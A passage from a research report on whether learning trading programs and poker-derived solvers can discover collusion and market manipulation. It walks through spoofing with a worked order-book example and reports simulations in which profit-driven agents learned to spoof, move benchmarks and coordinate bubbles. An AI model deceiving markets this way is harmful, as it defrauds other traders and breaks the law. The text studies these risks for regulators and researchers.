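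Over-pruning should not affect a solver either. After an unlucky loss, CFR would keep evaluating large orders without having to place them, and would find that they are profitable on average.

The game with two sellers is harder to judge and also the closest to a task that a trading firm might give a solver. Much like a hand of poker, it has hidden information, a fixed number of steps and consequences that build up from step to step. A solver would therefore plan over the whole sale and could learn to react to the other seller's earlier trades. The PPO programs held back from competing even though, in theory, a known final step works against collusion.

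If its training included enough deviations, a solver would probably learn a more profitable response than their punishments, which cost the punisher more than necessary. That response would hurt the deviator less and so weaken the deterrent. But in the PPO experiments, deviations of the tested kind became rarer as training went on. If the same happened with CFR, it might never correct a punishment that deviations no longer trigger.

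## Manipulation in models and simulations: can deception be the profitable strategy?

Collusion needs a compatible rival, which a program trained separately by another firm may not be. Manipulation takes only one program, as long as other traders react to its misleading orders. Economists have shown that deceptive orders can stay profitable even when everyone knows that some orders are deceptive. In simulations, learning programs have discovered such orders without being instructed to deceive. Whether deception stays profitable depends largely on whether the other traders learn from their losses.

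### Spoofing in a small order book

Suppose that the order book for a share contains these waiting orders:

| Price in dollars | Shares for sale | Shares wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 100.03 | 600 | |
| 100.02 | 500 | |
| 100.00 | | 500 |
| 99.99 | | 600 |

A trader who wants to sell 300 shares could sell them immediately at 100.00. Offering them at 100.02 would bring in two cents more per share, but 500 shares are already waiting at that price and have priority. Buyers would have to take 800 shares before the trader had sold everything.

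A spoofer offers the 300 shares at 100.02 and then adds an order to buy 3,000 shares at 100.00, intending to cancel it. The best quotes now show 3,500 shares wanted and only 800 for sale. Other traders expect the price to rise and hurry to buy at 100.02. Once they have bought the 300 shares, the spoofer cancels the large order. The spoofer has earned 6 dollars and can reverse the trick to buy the shares back cheaply. If a large seller arrives before the order is canceled, however, the spoofer may have to buy all 3,000 shares, and a fall of two cents would then cost 60 dollars.

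The large order works only if other traders react to it, and they do because waiting orders usually contain information. *Spoofing and its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and Guan, 2022) classifies spoofing as quote-driven manipulation because it works through posted orders rather than trades. Under the paper's theory, when a large buy order arrives at the best bid and the sell orders don't change, traders respond as if good news had arrived.

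Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measured this response on the Nasdaq exchange. They describe the tilt of the book by

$$\omega=\frac{V_b-V_a}{V_b+V_a}$$

where $V_b$ is the number of shares waiting at the best bid and $V_a$ the number at the best ask. They call the book buy-heavy when ω is above one third and sell-heavy when it is below minus one third. In the example, the spoof order raises ω from −0.23 to 0.63.

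In April 2023, immediate buy orders for Apple shares arrived about once every two seconds when the order book was buy-heavy and about once every 17 seconds when it was sell-heavy. The orders were smaller in a buy-heavy book, but traders still bought nearly four times more shares per second than in a sell-heavy one. An offer to sell Cisco shares at the best ask had a 3.8% chance of executing within a second in a buy-heavy book, compared with 1.5% in a balanced one.

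Most of these imbalances presumably came from genuine orders. A spoofed imbalance lacks the real demand that normally comes with a buy-heavy book, so its effect could be smaller than these figures suggest.

### How far the comparison with bluffing goes

Bluffs and spoof orders both need honest bets or orders to hide among. A poker player's bluffs are believable because the same player sometimes has a strong hand, so bluffing too often makes that player's strong bets less believable too. On an anonymous exchange, a spoofer's orders are believable because other traders post honest ones. If spoofing makes the order book less believable, the harm is spread across the whole market, so an individual spoofer has much less reason than a poker player to limit how often they deceive.

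Poker players accept bluffing as part of the game, and traders once took a similar view of spoofing. *Spoofing* (MacKenzie, 2022) describes the practice as a formerly valued skill in face-to-face trading that has become a crime punishable by jail. A solver calculates only with the payoffs and actions in its model, so unless developers add a penalty or remove the action, it evaluates an illegal order like any other, by how much money it earns.

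### Why spoofing survives when everyone expects it

One might expect spoofing to disappear once other traders understand it. Williams and Skrzypacz (2021), in *Spoofing in Equilibrium*, show that it need not.

In their model, an asset is worth either 1 or −1, with equal probability. A fraction α of traders know its value, and the rest buy or sell for unrelated reasons. A competitive market maker sets the price at the asset's expected value, given the orders it has seen. Most traders have one chance to trade, and with probability γ they cancel their order for an innocent reason, such as a client's change of mind. A minority, the long-term traders, have two chances in a row, but the market maker cannot tell that the same person has returned.

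A long-term trader who buys directly pays α, because with probability α the buyer knows that the asset is worth 1, and otherwise the order contains no information.

The trader could instead place an order to sell, cancel it, and then buy. The market maker sees a cancelled sale followed by a purchase. If both orders came from one spoofer, somebody wanted to buy all along and the asset is worth α on average. If they came from two different people, one wanted to sell and the other to buy. These two signals offset each other, so the asset is worth zero on average. The market maker weighs the two possibilities and charges

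$$\alpha\cdot\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\bar\lambda)\,\gamma\,(1-\alpha^2)/2}$$

Here λ is the share of traders who spoof and $\bar\lambda$ is the share who have the opportunity to. The large fraction is the probability that a spoofer produced the pattern. It is below 1 as long as honest traders sometimes cancel, so the spoofer pays less than α.

Suppose that 70% of traders are informed, 30% can spoof and all of them do, and honest traders cancel 60% of the time. A cancelled sale followed by a purchase then comes from a spoofer about 74% of the time. The market maker knows this but still has to charge only 0.52, compared with 0.70 for a direct purchase. If honest traders never cancelled, every cancellation would reveal a spoofer and the discount would disappear.

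The market maker breaks even, so other traders pay for the discount. In the same example, when the asset is worth 1, the gap between the average buying and selling prices widens from 1.08 to 1.19. Spoofing also makes prices less accurate and more volatile.

Williams and Skrzypacz then add an expected penalty *k* for spoofers. People keep taking up spoofing until the discount has shrunk to *k*, which happens when

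$$\lambda=\frac{\gamma}{2k}(1-\bar\lambda)(\alpha-k)(1-\alpha^2)$$

unless this exceeds the number who have the opportunity. With a penalty of 0.3, the share of traders who spoof falls from 30% to 14%. It would be 6% if only 40% of traders were informed, because orders would then hardly move the price. It would be 8% if 90% were informed, because informed traders all trade in the same direction and a reversal would look suspicious. Spoofing should therefore be most common in markets of intermediate liquidity. The formula also makes it proportional to γ, so honest high-frequency traders who cancel constantly provide cover for spoofers.

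Without a penalty, spoofing in this game gets long-term traders a better price than direct trading however many others spoof, so direct trading is strictly dominated. By Gibson's theorem, regret matching stops playing strictly dominated actions. CFR would therefore learn to spoof here, for the same reason it learns to compete in a one-round pricing game.

The model removes one risk of spoofing, since nobody can execute the false order before the spoofer cancels it. Williams and Skrzypacz also use simplified orders instead of a full order book, although they argue that the same forces would operate in a full one.

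### Solving a simulated market

A realistic order book is too complicated for formulas of this kind, so *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) used empirical game-theoretic analysis, which estimates payoffs by simulation and then solves for an equilibrium. This is the closest published research on manipulation has come to poker solvers' methods.

The researchers begin with a short list of complete trading strategies. They simulate the market many times with different numbers of traders using each strategy, and record the average profits. These averages form the payoff table of a much smaller game, in which each trader only chooses which strategy to adopt. A standard algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium of that game.

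As an invented example, suppose a spoofer is active and traders can either ignore the order book or use it to predict prices. Traders who ignore the book always earn 100. Those who use it earn 106 if hardly anyone else does, but only 97 if everyone does, because the spoofer can then move the price further. If their profit falls linearly as more traders use the book, the two strategies earn the same when two thirds of traders use it, and nobody gains by switching. The spoofer has driven some traders away from the book but can still mislead the two thirds who still use it.

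Wang, Hoang and colleagues compared two kinds of trading strategy in simulated markets with a changing fundamental value. Zero-intelligence traders ignored the order book, while heuristic belief learners used it to estimate how likely an order at each price was to execute. The learners made prices more accurate and increased the total gains from trade, but they also made manipulation possible. Simple spoofing strategies misled them, distorted prices and reduced the total gains. Some traders still used the learning strategy in equilibrium because they benefited from the information in the order book despite the spoofing.

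Williams and Skrzypacz's finding that a market can remain vulnerable to spoofing after its participants have adapted therefore also holds in the model of Wang, Hoang and colleagues. But their traders could adapt only by choosing from a fixed list of strategies, so they could not learn to filter out suspicious orders unless the researchers added a strategy that did so. CFR would adjust the response to each pattern of orders separately, which might leave spoofers fewer opportunities.

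The researchers also supplied the spoofing strategy. The method can test whether such a strategy is profitable, but a program that learns from its own trades must first discover it.

### Programs that discover spoofing

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), an early study, came close to assuming that manipulation is profitable. It represented an investor's progress as moves on a small grid, where an obstacle stood for a contract that was hard to buy. An honest trader had to go around the obstacle, but a manipulator could place an order that moved it out of the way. From one starting point, the manipulator reached the goal in two moves and the honest trader in four.

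A standard planning method found that manipulation was among the best actions in most positions when it cost the same as honest trading. Raising its cost from 1 to 4.53, as a fine would, meant it was no longer optimal in any position. Making manipulation unreliable was less effective, since manipulative orders remained optimal in some positions even when they moved the obstacle only 10% of the time. But Martínez-Miranda and colleagues had written both the manipulative actions and their effect into the model, so the study is better evidence about how to deter manipulation than about whether an algorithm would discover it.

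In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) let a program choose among ordinary trading actions and learn from its profits. The simulated market had 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 traders that compared the price with their own estimate of value, and ten high-frequency traders that predicted short-term price movements from the order book. Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand to confirm that spoofing was profitable in this market, then trained neural networks to recognize spoofing from sequences of 20 orders and cancellations.

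Next, a Q-learning program replaced the spoofer. It could buy immediately, place a buy order slightly below the current price, sell its holding, cancel its orders, refresh them or do nothing. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small cost for each message to the exchange. After ten simulated days of training, it had learned to hold shares, place large buy orders that attracted the high-frequency traders, and sell to them at the higher price.

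Byrd compared this program with several others. The recognizer's score runs from 0 to 1, and a high score means a sequence looks like spoofing.

| Program | Average daily profit in dollars | Average recognizer score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | 517 | 0.000 |
| Fixed spoofing rules | 48,627 | 0.842 |
| Q-learning, unable to leave or cancel orders | 405 | 0.000 |
| Q-learning, unrestricted | 61,764 | 0.755 |
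| Q-learning, reward reduced for spoofing | 19,987 | 0.072 |
| Q-learning, spoofing actions made less likely | 21,871 | 0.043 |

The table shows the unrestricted program's profit with buy orders of 2,500 shares. With orders of 1,500 it earned 120,997, more than the hand-written spoofer. It also had rare but very large losses, probably when someone traded against its false orders.

This is good evidence that a program told only to make money can learn to spoof, but the simulated market was easy to exploit. Each high-frequency trader kept following the same rule while losing hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, whereas real firms would have switched their programs off. The learning program also had the fastest connection to the exchange.

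By a rough calculation from Byrd's averages, the ten high-frequency traders together lost about $5 million a day with orders of 1,500 shares. The spoofer collected only about 2% of that, and nearly all the rest went to the thousand ordinary traders, who happened to be on the other side of the mistaken trades. Spoofing can evidently do far more damage than the spoofer's profit suggests, although here the other traders benefited, unlike in Williams and Skrzypacz's model.

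The last two rows of the table show attempts to steer the program away from manipulation. In one, Byrd multiplied the profit from each successful sale by one minus the recognizer's score. In the other, the recognizer scored every possible next action, and the program became less likely to choose the suspicious ones. Both versions earned about a third of the unrestricted program's profit and avoided its worst losses.

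Byrd's conclusion that these guided programs learned to profit without spoofing may be too optimistic. They still earned around 40 times as much as the honest programs, and the high-frequency traders each still lost more than $80,000 a day, compared with less than $2,000 when the learning program could not place and cancel orders. The guided programs may have found other ways to mislead these traders. Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can prevent only behaviour the recognizer has learned to identify.

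### Ordinary actions in a deceptive order

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas reached a more general conclusion by studying the decision problem instead of one learning algorithm. Their market maker tries to earn the spread without holding too many shares. At each step, it can place a small or large order at the best bid or ask, trade immediately, or do nothing. Unfilled orders expire before the next step. Its payoff is the change in its wealth minus a penalty that grows with the square of its inventory.

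The program can spoof only by combining actions on this list. It places a large order on one side, then a small order on the other while the book is still tilted. The tilt outlasts the large order because other traders take time to react and add orders of their own.

The tactic takes up a step that the program could have used to trade honestly. If a market maker wants to sell Cisco shares in a balanced book, the Nasdaq figures imply that offering them honestly for two seconds gives about a 3.0% chance of a sale, provided the book stays balanced. Placing a large buy order in the first second and offering the shares in the next gives 3.8%. For Apple, the honest approach gives the higher chance, 24% compared with 19%.

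Spoofing can still be profitable in a stock like Apple, because the market maker may profit even if somebody executes the large order. It buys the shares at the bid and can try to sell them quickly at the ask while the order book is tilted. Cartea and colleagues say that earlier research had not considered this motive. This complicates the comparison with bluffing, because the order is both a false signal and an offer that may be profitable if accepted.

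In every stock the researchers examined, the optimal strategy included spoofing for some range of the inventory penalty. Market makers spoofed more often when they tolerated more inventory and less often when the spread was narrower. The optimal strategy also included spoofing when trading had a fixed end and the researchers solved the problem backwards from the last step. The result applies to any algorithm that finds the optimal strategy in this setting, not only Q-learning, so a poker solver given the same model should find the same strategy.

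In the model, though, other traders respond to the tilt in the same way no matter how often the market maker has misled them. Cartea and colleagues did relax the assumption that a large order always tilts the book, and the result still held as long as large orders tilted it often enough.

They also added a second market maker. When the two programs trained separately beforehand, they sometimes coordinated their spoofing and sometimes interfered with each other, depending on how many shares each held at the start. When they learned together in the market, they coordinated, and one took advantage of the tilt the other had created. Separately trained programs had similar trouble colluding in the pricing simulations, but in this market each could also spoof alone.

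### Moving a benchmark with real trades

A program can also manipulate prices without cancelling orders. Many financial contracts pay according to a benchmark, a published figure such as the average price of a share's trades during a certain hour. Suppose a trader holds a contract that pays 10,000 dollars for every dollar the benchmark rises. Buying 500 shares at 20 cents more than they are worth loses the trader 100 dollars, but if the purchases raise the benchmark by five cents, the contract pays an extra 500 dollars.

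*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports a 2023 finding by Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Michael Wellman that a program trained to maximize profit learned to manipulate a benchmark. This tactic is more like a poker bluff than spoofing is, because the trader risks real money to create a false impression. But it works even if no opponent is fooled, because a contract tied to the benchmark pays by formula. A solver would discover the tactic wherever its payoffs included such a contract. A firm could remove the incentive by training the program on trading profit alone, since the manipulative trades themselves lose money.

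### Bubbles that programs build together

A program can also profit from moving the price with real orders if other traders follow price trends. Positive-feedback investors, also called momentum traders, buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. A speculator can push the price up, wait for these investors to push it higher, and sell to them.

Suppose a share is worth $100 and each unit bought or sold moves its price by $1. Two speculators each buy one unit, paying $101 on average and lifting the price to $102. The feedback investors react to the $2 rise by buying four units, which lifts the price to $106. The speculators then sell their two units for an average of $105, so each earns $4. A speculator acting alone would lift the price by only $1, attract half as much feedback buying, and earn $2.

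In the game between two informed traders, each trader's purchases reduced the other's profit, so they gained by holding back. Here each speculator's purchases increase the other's profit, and they gain by trading aggressively at the same time.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied programs in such a market in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026). The programs in their earlier collusion study used what Goldstein calls reactive Q-learning, which responds to past outcomes. The programs in the 2026 study used "coupled" Q-learning, which gives them some structure for anticipating how today's trades will change later conditions.

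When feedback trading was strong, the planning programs learned to create bubbles without communicating. After good news raised the asset's true value, they bought together until the price was well above that value, then coordinated their selling as the price returned to it. They could also do the reverse with falling prices. Goldstein contrasts this with competitive trading and the behaviour of the reactive programs.

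Dou and colleagues identify two weak points in this kind of coordination. Once the bubble is large, each speculator has an incentive to sell early. In the example, one who sells first gets 105.50 instead of 105 and leaves the other with 104.50. If no large bubble develops, there is little profit to withhold from a speculator who broke the plan. The programs overcame these problems with compounded price-trigger rules, which were more complex than the triggers that sustained restraint in the earlier study.

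The underlying idea is older than learning programs. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) credits De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann with showing that rational speculators may amplify feedback trading instead of correcting it. The paper derives a similar result for learning programs that trade with an automated market maker, which sets prices by formula. There, the outcome can depend on where learning starts.

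Unlike a spoofer, these speculators intend every order to execute, so their trading would be harder to distinguish from ordinary enthusiasm about good news. The strategy requires feedback investors who keep chasing prices. If those investors learned to stop, the speculators would have nobody to sell to at 105.

### From planning programs to poker solvers

A learning program that plans is more like a poker solver, because both look ahead to what could follow an order, while plain Q-learning has to learn this by repetition. Planning programs and solvers should therefore find it easier than plain Q-learning does to discover tactics that lose money at first, such as buying above fair value to attract followers.

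The most important remaining difference is whether the victims learn. In a solver's self-play, the opponents learn too, which limits bluffing. Dou's feedback investors and Byrd's high-frequency traders follow fixed rules. If a solver's developers made such traders full players in the game, CFR would train them to stop reacting whenever reacting lost money. Some deception could still survive, as it does in Williams and Skrzypacz's equilibrium.

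A trading firm probably would not model the market that way, because it cannot represent thousands of other traders as equally capable solvers and it has data on their past behavior. The natural shortcut is to estimate their habits from that data and treat them as part of the environment. The solver would then look for the most profitable response to those habits, and only the accuracy of the estimates would limit its use of deception.

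Whether the program learned to deceive would also depend on the simulator. Many traders test strategies by replaying recorded prices, which do not change when the program places an order. A program trained this way cannot learn to spoof, because its false orders have no effect. Byrd used a market of simulated traders so that they could react to orders. Firms that want to know what their large orders will cost also need a simulator that reacts, and a program trained in one could learn to manipulate the market.

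The methods also differ in predictability. Q-learning normally settles on one action in each situation, which makes its spoofing repetitive. A solver facing traders who could recognize a pattern would have an incentive to mix false orders with real ones, just as it mixes jacks with kings when betting in poker.

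## Observation: poker-derived trading firms and signs of tacit collusion in real markets

At least one company that grew out of poker research now trades in the American stock market. Outsiders know who founded it and what its investors claim about it, but not which algorithm it runs. The best field evidence of tacit collusion comes instead from human stock dealers in the 1990s and petrol stations in Germany.

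### EquiLibre Technologies

EquiLibre's three founders, Martin Schmid, Matej Moravčík and Rudolf Kadlec, worked together on game-playing programs at Google DeepMind before starting the company in Prague. Schmid and Moravčík had also co-authored DeepStack. According to Bloomberg News' *Ex-DeepMind Trio Bring Algos, AI Poker Prowess to Tower Research* (2024), the founders spent more than a year on a prototype. In late 2023 they agreed to work exclusively with Tower Research Capital, a high-frequency market maker in New York that gets trading signals from many independent teams. This gave EquiLibre access to data and spared it much of the regulatory work. Schmid said the company would stay independent but would not trade on its own.

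EquiLibre raised more money in mid-2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI stock trading startup EquiLibre raises funding at a $500M+ valuation* (2026) reports that the investment firm Creandum led the round, that the amount raised is undisclosed, and that most of the money will go into computing power. The round valued the company at €438 million, up from €122.8 million in the previous round, according to The Recursive.

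Published figures for its trading volume differ about twentyfold. Creandum puts it at billions of dollars a day, and SiliconANGLE at billions a month. Even the higher figure would be a small part of American share trading, which totals hundreds of billions of dollars a day.

EquiLibre also says that it has never had a losing month, though The Recursive notes that the company has published no supporting performance data. Steady profit is not a sign of collusion or manipulation, because firms that make huge numbers of small trades seldom lose for long. Virtu, another high-frequency market maker, reported in 2014 that it had lost money on one day out of 1,238. Suppose a program's average daily profit is half as large as the typical daily swing around that average. Over a month of 21 trading days, the average grows 21-fold but the typical swing only about 4.6-fold, so the probability of a losing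 month is about 1%. Such a program would have about an 80% chance of going 18 months without a losing month.

Asked about manipulation in UK Forum's *From Poker, to Google, to the New York Stock Exchange* (2025), a Charles University interview, Schmid said that EquiLibre has to design many safeguards to meet regulatory requirements. He also argued that a trader who makes money has either been lucky, which doesn't last, or has removed an inefficiency, which benefits everybody. But a trader can also make lasting profits at other traders' expense, as Byrd's spoofing program and Dou's speculators did in simulation. Schmid's argument may well describe EquiLibre's trading, but the firm's profits alone cannot establish that.

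No one has publicly alleged that EquiLibre's models have colluded or manipulated a market. Tower paid $67.4 million in 2019 to settle a spoofing case, but that case concerned orders its former traders placed in 2012 and 2013, about a decade before EquiLibre existed.

### Is it a poker solver?

People close to the company describe its methods in general terms. Gregorová, writing for an early investor, calls the platform "based on game theory and reinforcement learning". The notice for Schmid's talk at the Czech Technical University, *From Poker AI to Algorithmic Trading* (2025), refers to self-learning techniques from games. Schmid gives the most specific description in the UK Forum interview, where he says the company's computer at the New York Stock Exchange runs a neural network "trained with algorithms similar to those we used for poker".

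None of this shows that EquiLibre runs an equilibrium solver. Reinforcement learning covers any method that improves by trial and error, including the Q-learning and PPO programs in the simulations. A company can also use game theory to design a training method without computing an equilibrium of the market. Schmid's word "similar" could describe a close variant of CFR or a method that shares only the idea of learning through play.

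DeepStack re-solved part of the game before every action, which took seconds. A high-frequency trader may have to react in millionths of a second, so this step is unlikely to have been kept unchanged for trading. A network trained beforehand that produces an answer directly would be fast enough. Schmid told Bloomberg News that markets are so much noisier than games that nobody can "naively apply" standard learning algorithms to them, which also suggests substantial changes.

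The risk of collusion depends more on how the network learns than on what its developers call it. SiliconANGLE reports that the founders particularly emphasized carrying over self-play from DeepStack. The Recursive reports that the programs train on historical and live market data, then trade autonomously and keep adapting. The two accounts are compatible. A program could learn neither restraint nor spoofing from recorded prices alone, but self-play would give it rivals that react, and learning during live trading would let it adjust to other firms' software.

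If both descriptions are accurate, EquiLibre's programs have more of what collusion requires than Pluribus had. They would still need a reason to give up profit now for profit later, and neither description covers how the company defines the programs' reward or how far into the future it counts that reward.

### Other routes from poker to finance

Libratus co-developer Tuomas Sandholm has also tried to take poker methods into business. Carnegie Mellon University reports that his company Strategic Machine holds the exclusive licence to the Libratus technology. In *The State of Representing and Solving Imperfect-Information Games*, Sandholm lists finance among the company's fields of application, along with negotiation, cybersecurity, political campaigns and medical treatment planning. The notice for IJCAI's *Libratus live demonstration* also lists finance among many possible uses. None of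 these pages names a trading firm or market where the software is running. Sandholm's other company in this area, Strategy Robot, has products in use, but for defence.

Strategic Machine has a documented link to an equilibrium solver but no documented trading, while the reverse is true of EquiLibre.

Trading firms have also long used poker in recruiting because it tests how people estimate probabilities. *Sequoia, OpenAI, and Citadel Host Pokerbot Tournament at Harvard* (Sreedhar, 2026) reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities helped host a contest for student-built poker programs in November 2026. A firm may hire people who build good poker programs without using such programs to trade.

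### How common learning algorithms are in trading

Machine learning is widespread among specialised trading firms, but most of it is simpler than self-play. The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, examined four large proprietary traders (firms that trade with their own money) and reported in *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms* that 80% to 100% of their algorithms for liquid instruments, such as shares and futures, relied on machine learning. The models continuously predict an instrument's value, and the trading system changes or cancels orders accordingly.

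Most of these models used supervised learning, according to a summary of the AFM's *Machine Learning in Algorithmic Trading* (2023). Such a model learns to predict the next price from past order books and the prices that followed them. It doesn't choose or test actions, so by itself it cannot learn that a false order would be profitable. The AFM associated the increased risk of manipulation with reinforcement learning.

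Broader surveys find very little use of AI in trading. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators surveyed 728 firms in the third quarter of 2025. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) counts 836 uses of AI, of which ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. Only 5% of all uses were highly autonomous. In France, 90% of 69 financial firms used AI or planned to within a year. But the AMF's *The Use of AI by Financial Market Participants in France* (2026) found that only 1% of the 106 uses the firms described in detail applied directly to investment services. Most of the rest were office tools, such as assistants that summarize documents.

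These surveys probably understate how much trading involves learning algorithms. ESMA's respondents included 184 from Portugal and 135 from Malta, but only ten from Germany and eight from the Netherlands. Counting uses also gives a small fund's experiment the same weight as a system that trades all day. Six days before presenting its figures, ESMA (2026) issued guidance to supervisors that referred to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading. The guidance and the survey figures can both be right if a few firms with advanced software do a large part of the trading.

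The AFM's later study, *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), reports that trading by fully autonomous AI agents is not widespread and that people usually design the approvals for it. None of these figures shows how many firms use reinforcement learning, let alone equilibrium solvers.

One public example of reinforcement learning in a live market is an order type offered by the Nasdaq exchange. The order can trade only after a short wait, which protects patient investors from faster traders who react to price changes first. The wait was originally the same for every stock. In September 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a version in which a reinforcement learning program adjusts the wait separately for each stock, as often as every 30 seconds, using more than 140 measurements of the market. Nasdaq reported that in tests this version filled more orders, and prices moved less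 against investors after they traded.

This shows that a regulator will accept reinforcement learning as part of how a stock market operates. It provides little evidence about collusion, because the program sets a waiting time and doesn't trade for profit against a rival.

### The Nasdaq dealers who avoided odd eighths

The best-known evidence of coordinated restraint in a securities market involves human dealers. In the early 1990s, American shares traded in eighths of a dollar, and several dealers competed to quote prices for each Nasdaq stock. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (William Christie and Paul Schultz, 1994) compared 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks from 1991 with similar stocks on the New York and American exchanges.

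In 70 of the 100 Nasdaq stocks, including Apple, dealers hardly ever quoted prices ending in an odd eighth (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8), which should be common if dealers choose prices freely. When all quotes are in even eighths, the smallest possible spread is a quarter of a dollar. At that spread, buying 1,000 shares and selling them at unchanged quotes cost $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth. Christie and Schultz found that trading activity and other ordinary influences on spreads could not explain the pattern, and they raised the possibility that the dealers were implicitly colluding.

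Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. In a second paper, with Jeffrey Harris, Christie and Schultz showed that on 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began to use odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Intel and Apple followed on the next trading day. Individual quotes for Apple and Microsoft showed that almost all the dealers had changed together. The cost of dealing in these stocks had not halved overnight, so the sudden change is much stronger evidence of tacit collusion than the wide spreads alone.

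Some economists offered a more innocent explanation for the wide spreads. Brokers often sent their customers' orders to a favoured dealer who promised to match the best price anyone quoted, so a dealer who narrowed the spread won few extra orders but reduced everybody's earnings, including their own. This would have helped to keep spreads wide with or without an understanding among dealers. But it doesn't explain why so many dealers changed their quotes within a day of the news reports, when the arrangements with brokers hadn't changed.

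The restraint was only partly tacit. Dealers needed no agreement to maintain the pattern in the quotes, since any new dealer could see the convention on the screen and follow it. But the US Justice Department's investigation found that traders had also telephoned colleagues who narrowed their spreads and pressed them to stop.

The Nasdaq case shows that dozens of competitors, far more than in the simulations, can refrain from undercutting each other if the rule is simple enough and undercutting wins little business. But Nasdaq displayed each dealer's name next to the quote, so everyone could see who had broken the convention. Trading programs on an anonymous exchange would have to infer who had broken it from prices, and they could not telephone a rival to complain.

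### Higher margins at German petrol stations

The best field evidence on pricing software comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu. They issued it as a working paper in 2020, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published a revised version in 2024. The stations must report every price change to a public database, so the economists could follow thousands of competing sellers almost minute by minute. Software that adjusts petrol prices automatically became widely available in Germany around 2017.

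Nobody had a list of the stations that used it, so the economists looked for sudden, lasting changes in measures of a station's pricing, such as how often it changed prices, by how much, and how fast it reacted to a nearby rival. They treated a station as an adopter when several of these measures shifted at about the same time.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when it already expected higher margins. The economists therefore predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of the same brand had apparently adopted. A brand's headquarters usually decides whether to offer the software across its stations, and that decision shouldn't depend on conditions around any one station.

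In the working paper, adoption raised a station's average margin by 9%, but only if it had a competitor nearby. In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted, but rose by 28% when both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted.

Better forecasting alone can't easily explain this. More accurate demand predictions should also have helped stations with no competitors and stations whose only competitor had not adopted the software. The delay suggests that the programs needed time to learn not to undercut each other, or at least that the software did not raise prices immediately.

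There are other explanations for part of the result. The economists inferred which stations used the software from its supposed effects, so they may have misclassified some, and they couldn't see what the programs were doing. Some programs may have followed fixed rules for matching a rival's price. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, who studied online sellers of allergy medicine, showed in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that such rules can raise prices without any learned punishment. If one seller reacts within hours and its rival can change prices only once a week, the rival has less reason to cut its price because it knows the faster seller will match the cut almost immediately. Two stations could also have bought their software from the same supplier, which might have designed it to avoid price wars.

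The petrol study is therefore good evidence that automated pricing can weaken competition outside a laboratory, but weaker evidence of how it does so. Petrol stations also have visible prices and few nearby rivals, which makes them much more like the sellers in Calvano's simulations than like traders in a stock market.

### Why trading data are harder to read

No published field study has yet shown learning programs colluding in a securities or cryptocurrency market. AFM describes tacit collusion and spoofing by self-learning programs as possibilities, and illustrates the danger with a program that exploited a loophole in a boat-racing game. It gives no example from a real market.

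One reason is that outsiders don't know who runs which algorithm. Orders on many exchanges carry no public name, whereas a petrol station has an address and a brand. Trading firms also update their software often and without announcement, so there may be no sudden change in behaviour for researchers to find. Public blockchains help a little, because every completed transaction is tied to an account. In *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), Philip Daian and colleagues used these records to follow individual trading bots as they bid against each other for priority. But an account doesn't identify the algorithm behind it, and one firm can run many accounts.

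Researchers also cannot observe what prices or profits would have been under competition. In the example of the share worth 110 or 90 dollars, an ask of 103 is above the competitive level if one trader in five is informed but equal to it if three in ten are, so a researcher who sees only the quote can't tell whether it is competitive.

Later prices give a better clue. Suppose many customers buy at 103. If the share's average value afterwards is 102, the market maker earned a dollar per share from them. If it is 103, the market maker earned nothing, and the wide spread only covered losses to informed traders. Economists can measure this in real data. But even competing market makers must earn enough to cover fast connections, exchange fees and the risk of holding shares. An outsider who finds that a firm earns ten cents per share can't tell, without seeing its accounts, whether a competitive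 firm would need two of those cents or all ten.

Restraint among informed traders is even harder to detect. In Dou's low-noise market, restraint only made the price react slightly less to the news. To notice that, a researcher would have to know how large the news was, which only the speculators knew when they traded.

Researchers cannot force a real firm to undercut its rivals, so they have to wait for another disturbance to the market, such as the arrival of a competitor. In *High-Frequency Trading Competition* (2019), Jonathan Brogaard and Corey Garriott studied the Canadian exchange Alpha as 11 high-frequency firms entered it over four years. As more of them arrived, spreads narrowed towards those on the larger Toronto exchange, and trading became cheaper for everybody else.

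That looks like competition, but it also means that the first firms earned more before others arrived. Ordinary competition between a small number of firms would produce the same pattern without collusion. Brogaard and Garriott found that the firms behaved more like competitors choosing quantities, as in the game between two informed traders, than like competitors choosing prices. If more traders join that game and all of them compete, the profit per share falls from a third of a dollar with two traders to a twelfth with eleven.

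Concentration could still make collusion easier. AFM warns that when a few firms dominate trading, they can more easily signal who they are through their orders and adapt to particular rivals. A program that recognized a rival's trading pattern could punish that rival selectively, even on an exchange that hides traders' names.

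## Enforcement: what spoofing cases and competition law require

Researchers who study trading data see orders and prices, while investigators can also demand a firm's code and messages and question its employees. Most successful spoofing cases have used such evidence to prove what a person intended. This works badly when a program learned the strategy without being asked to. Competition law has a similar gap because it punishes agreements between firms, and learning programs can hold back from competing without an agreement.

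### Intent in America, effects in Europe

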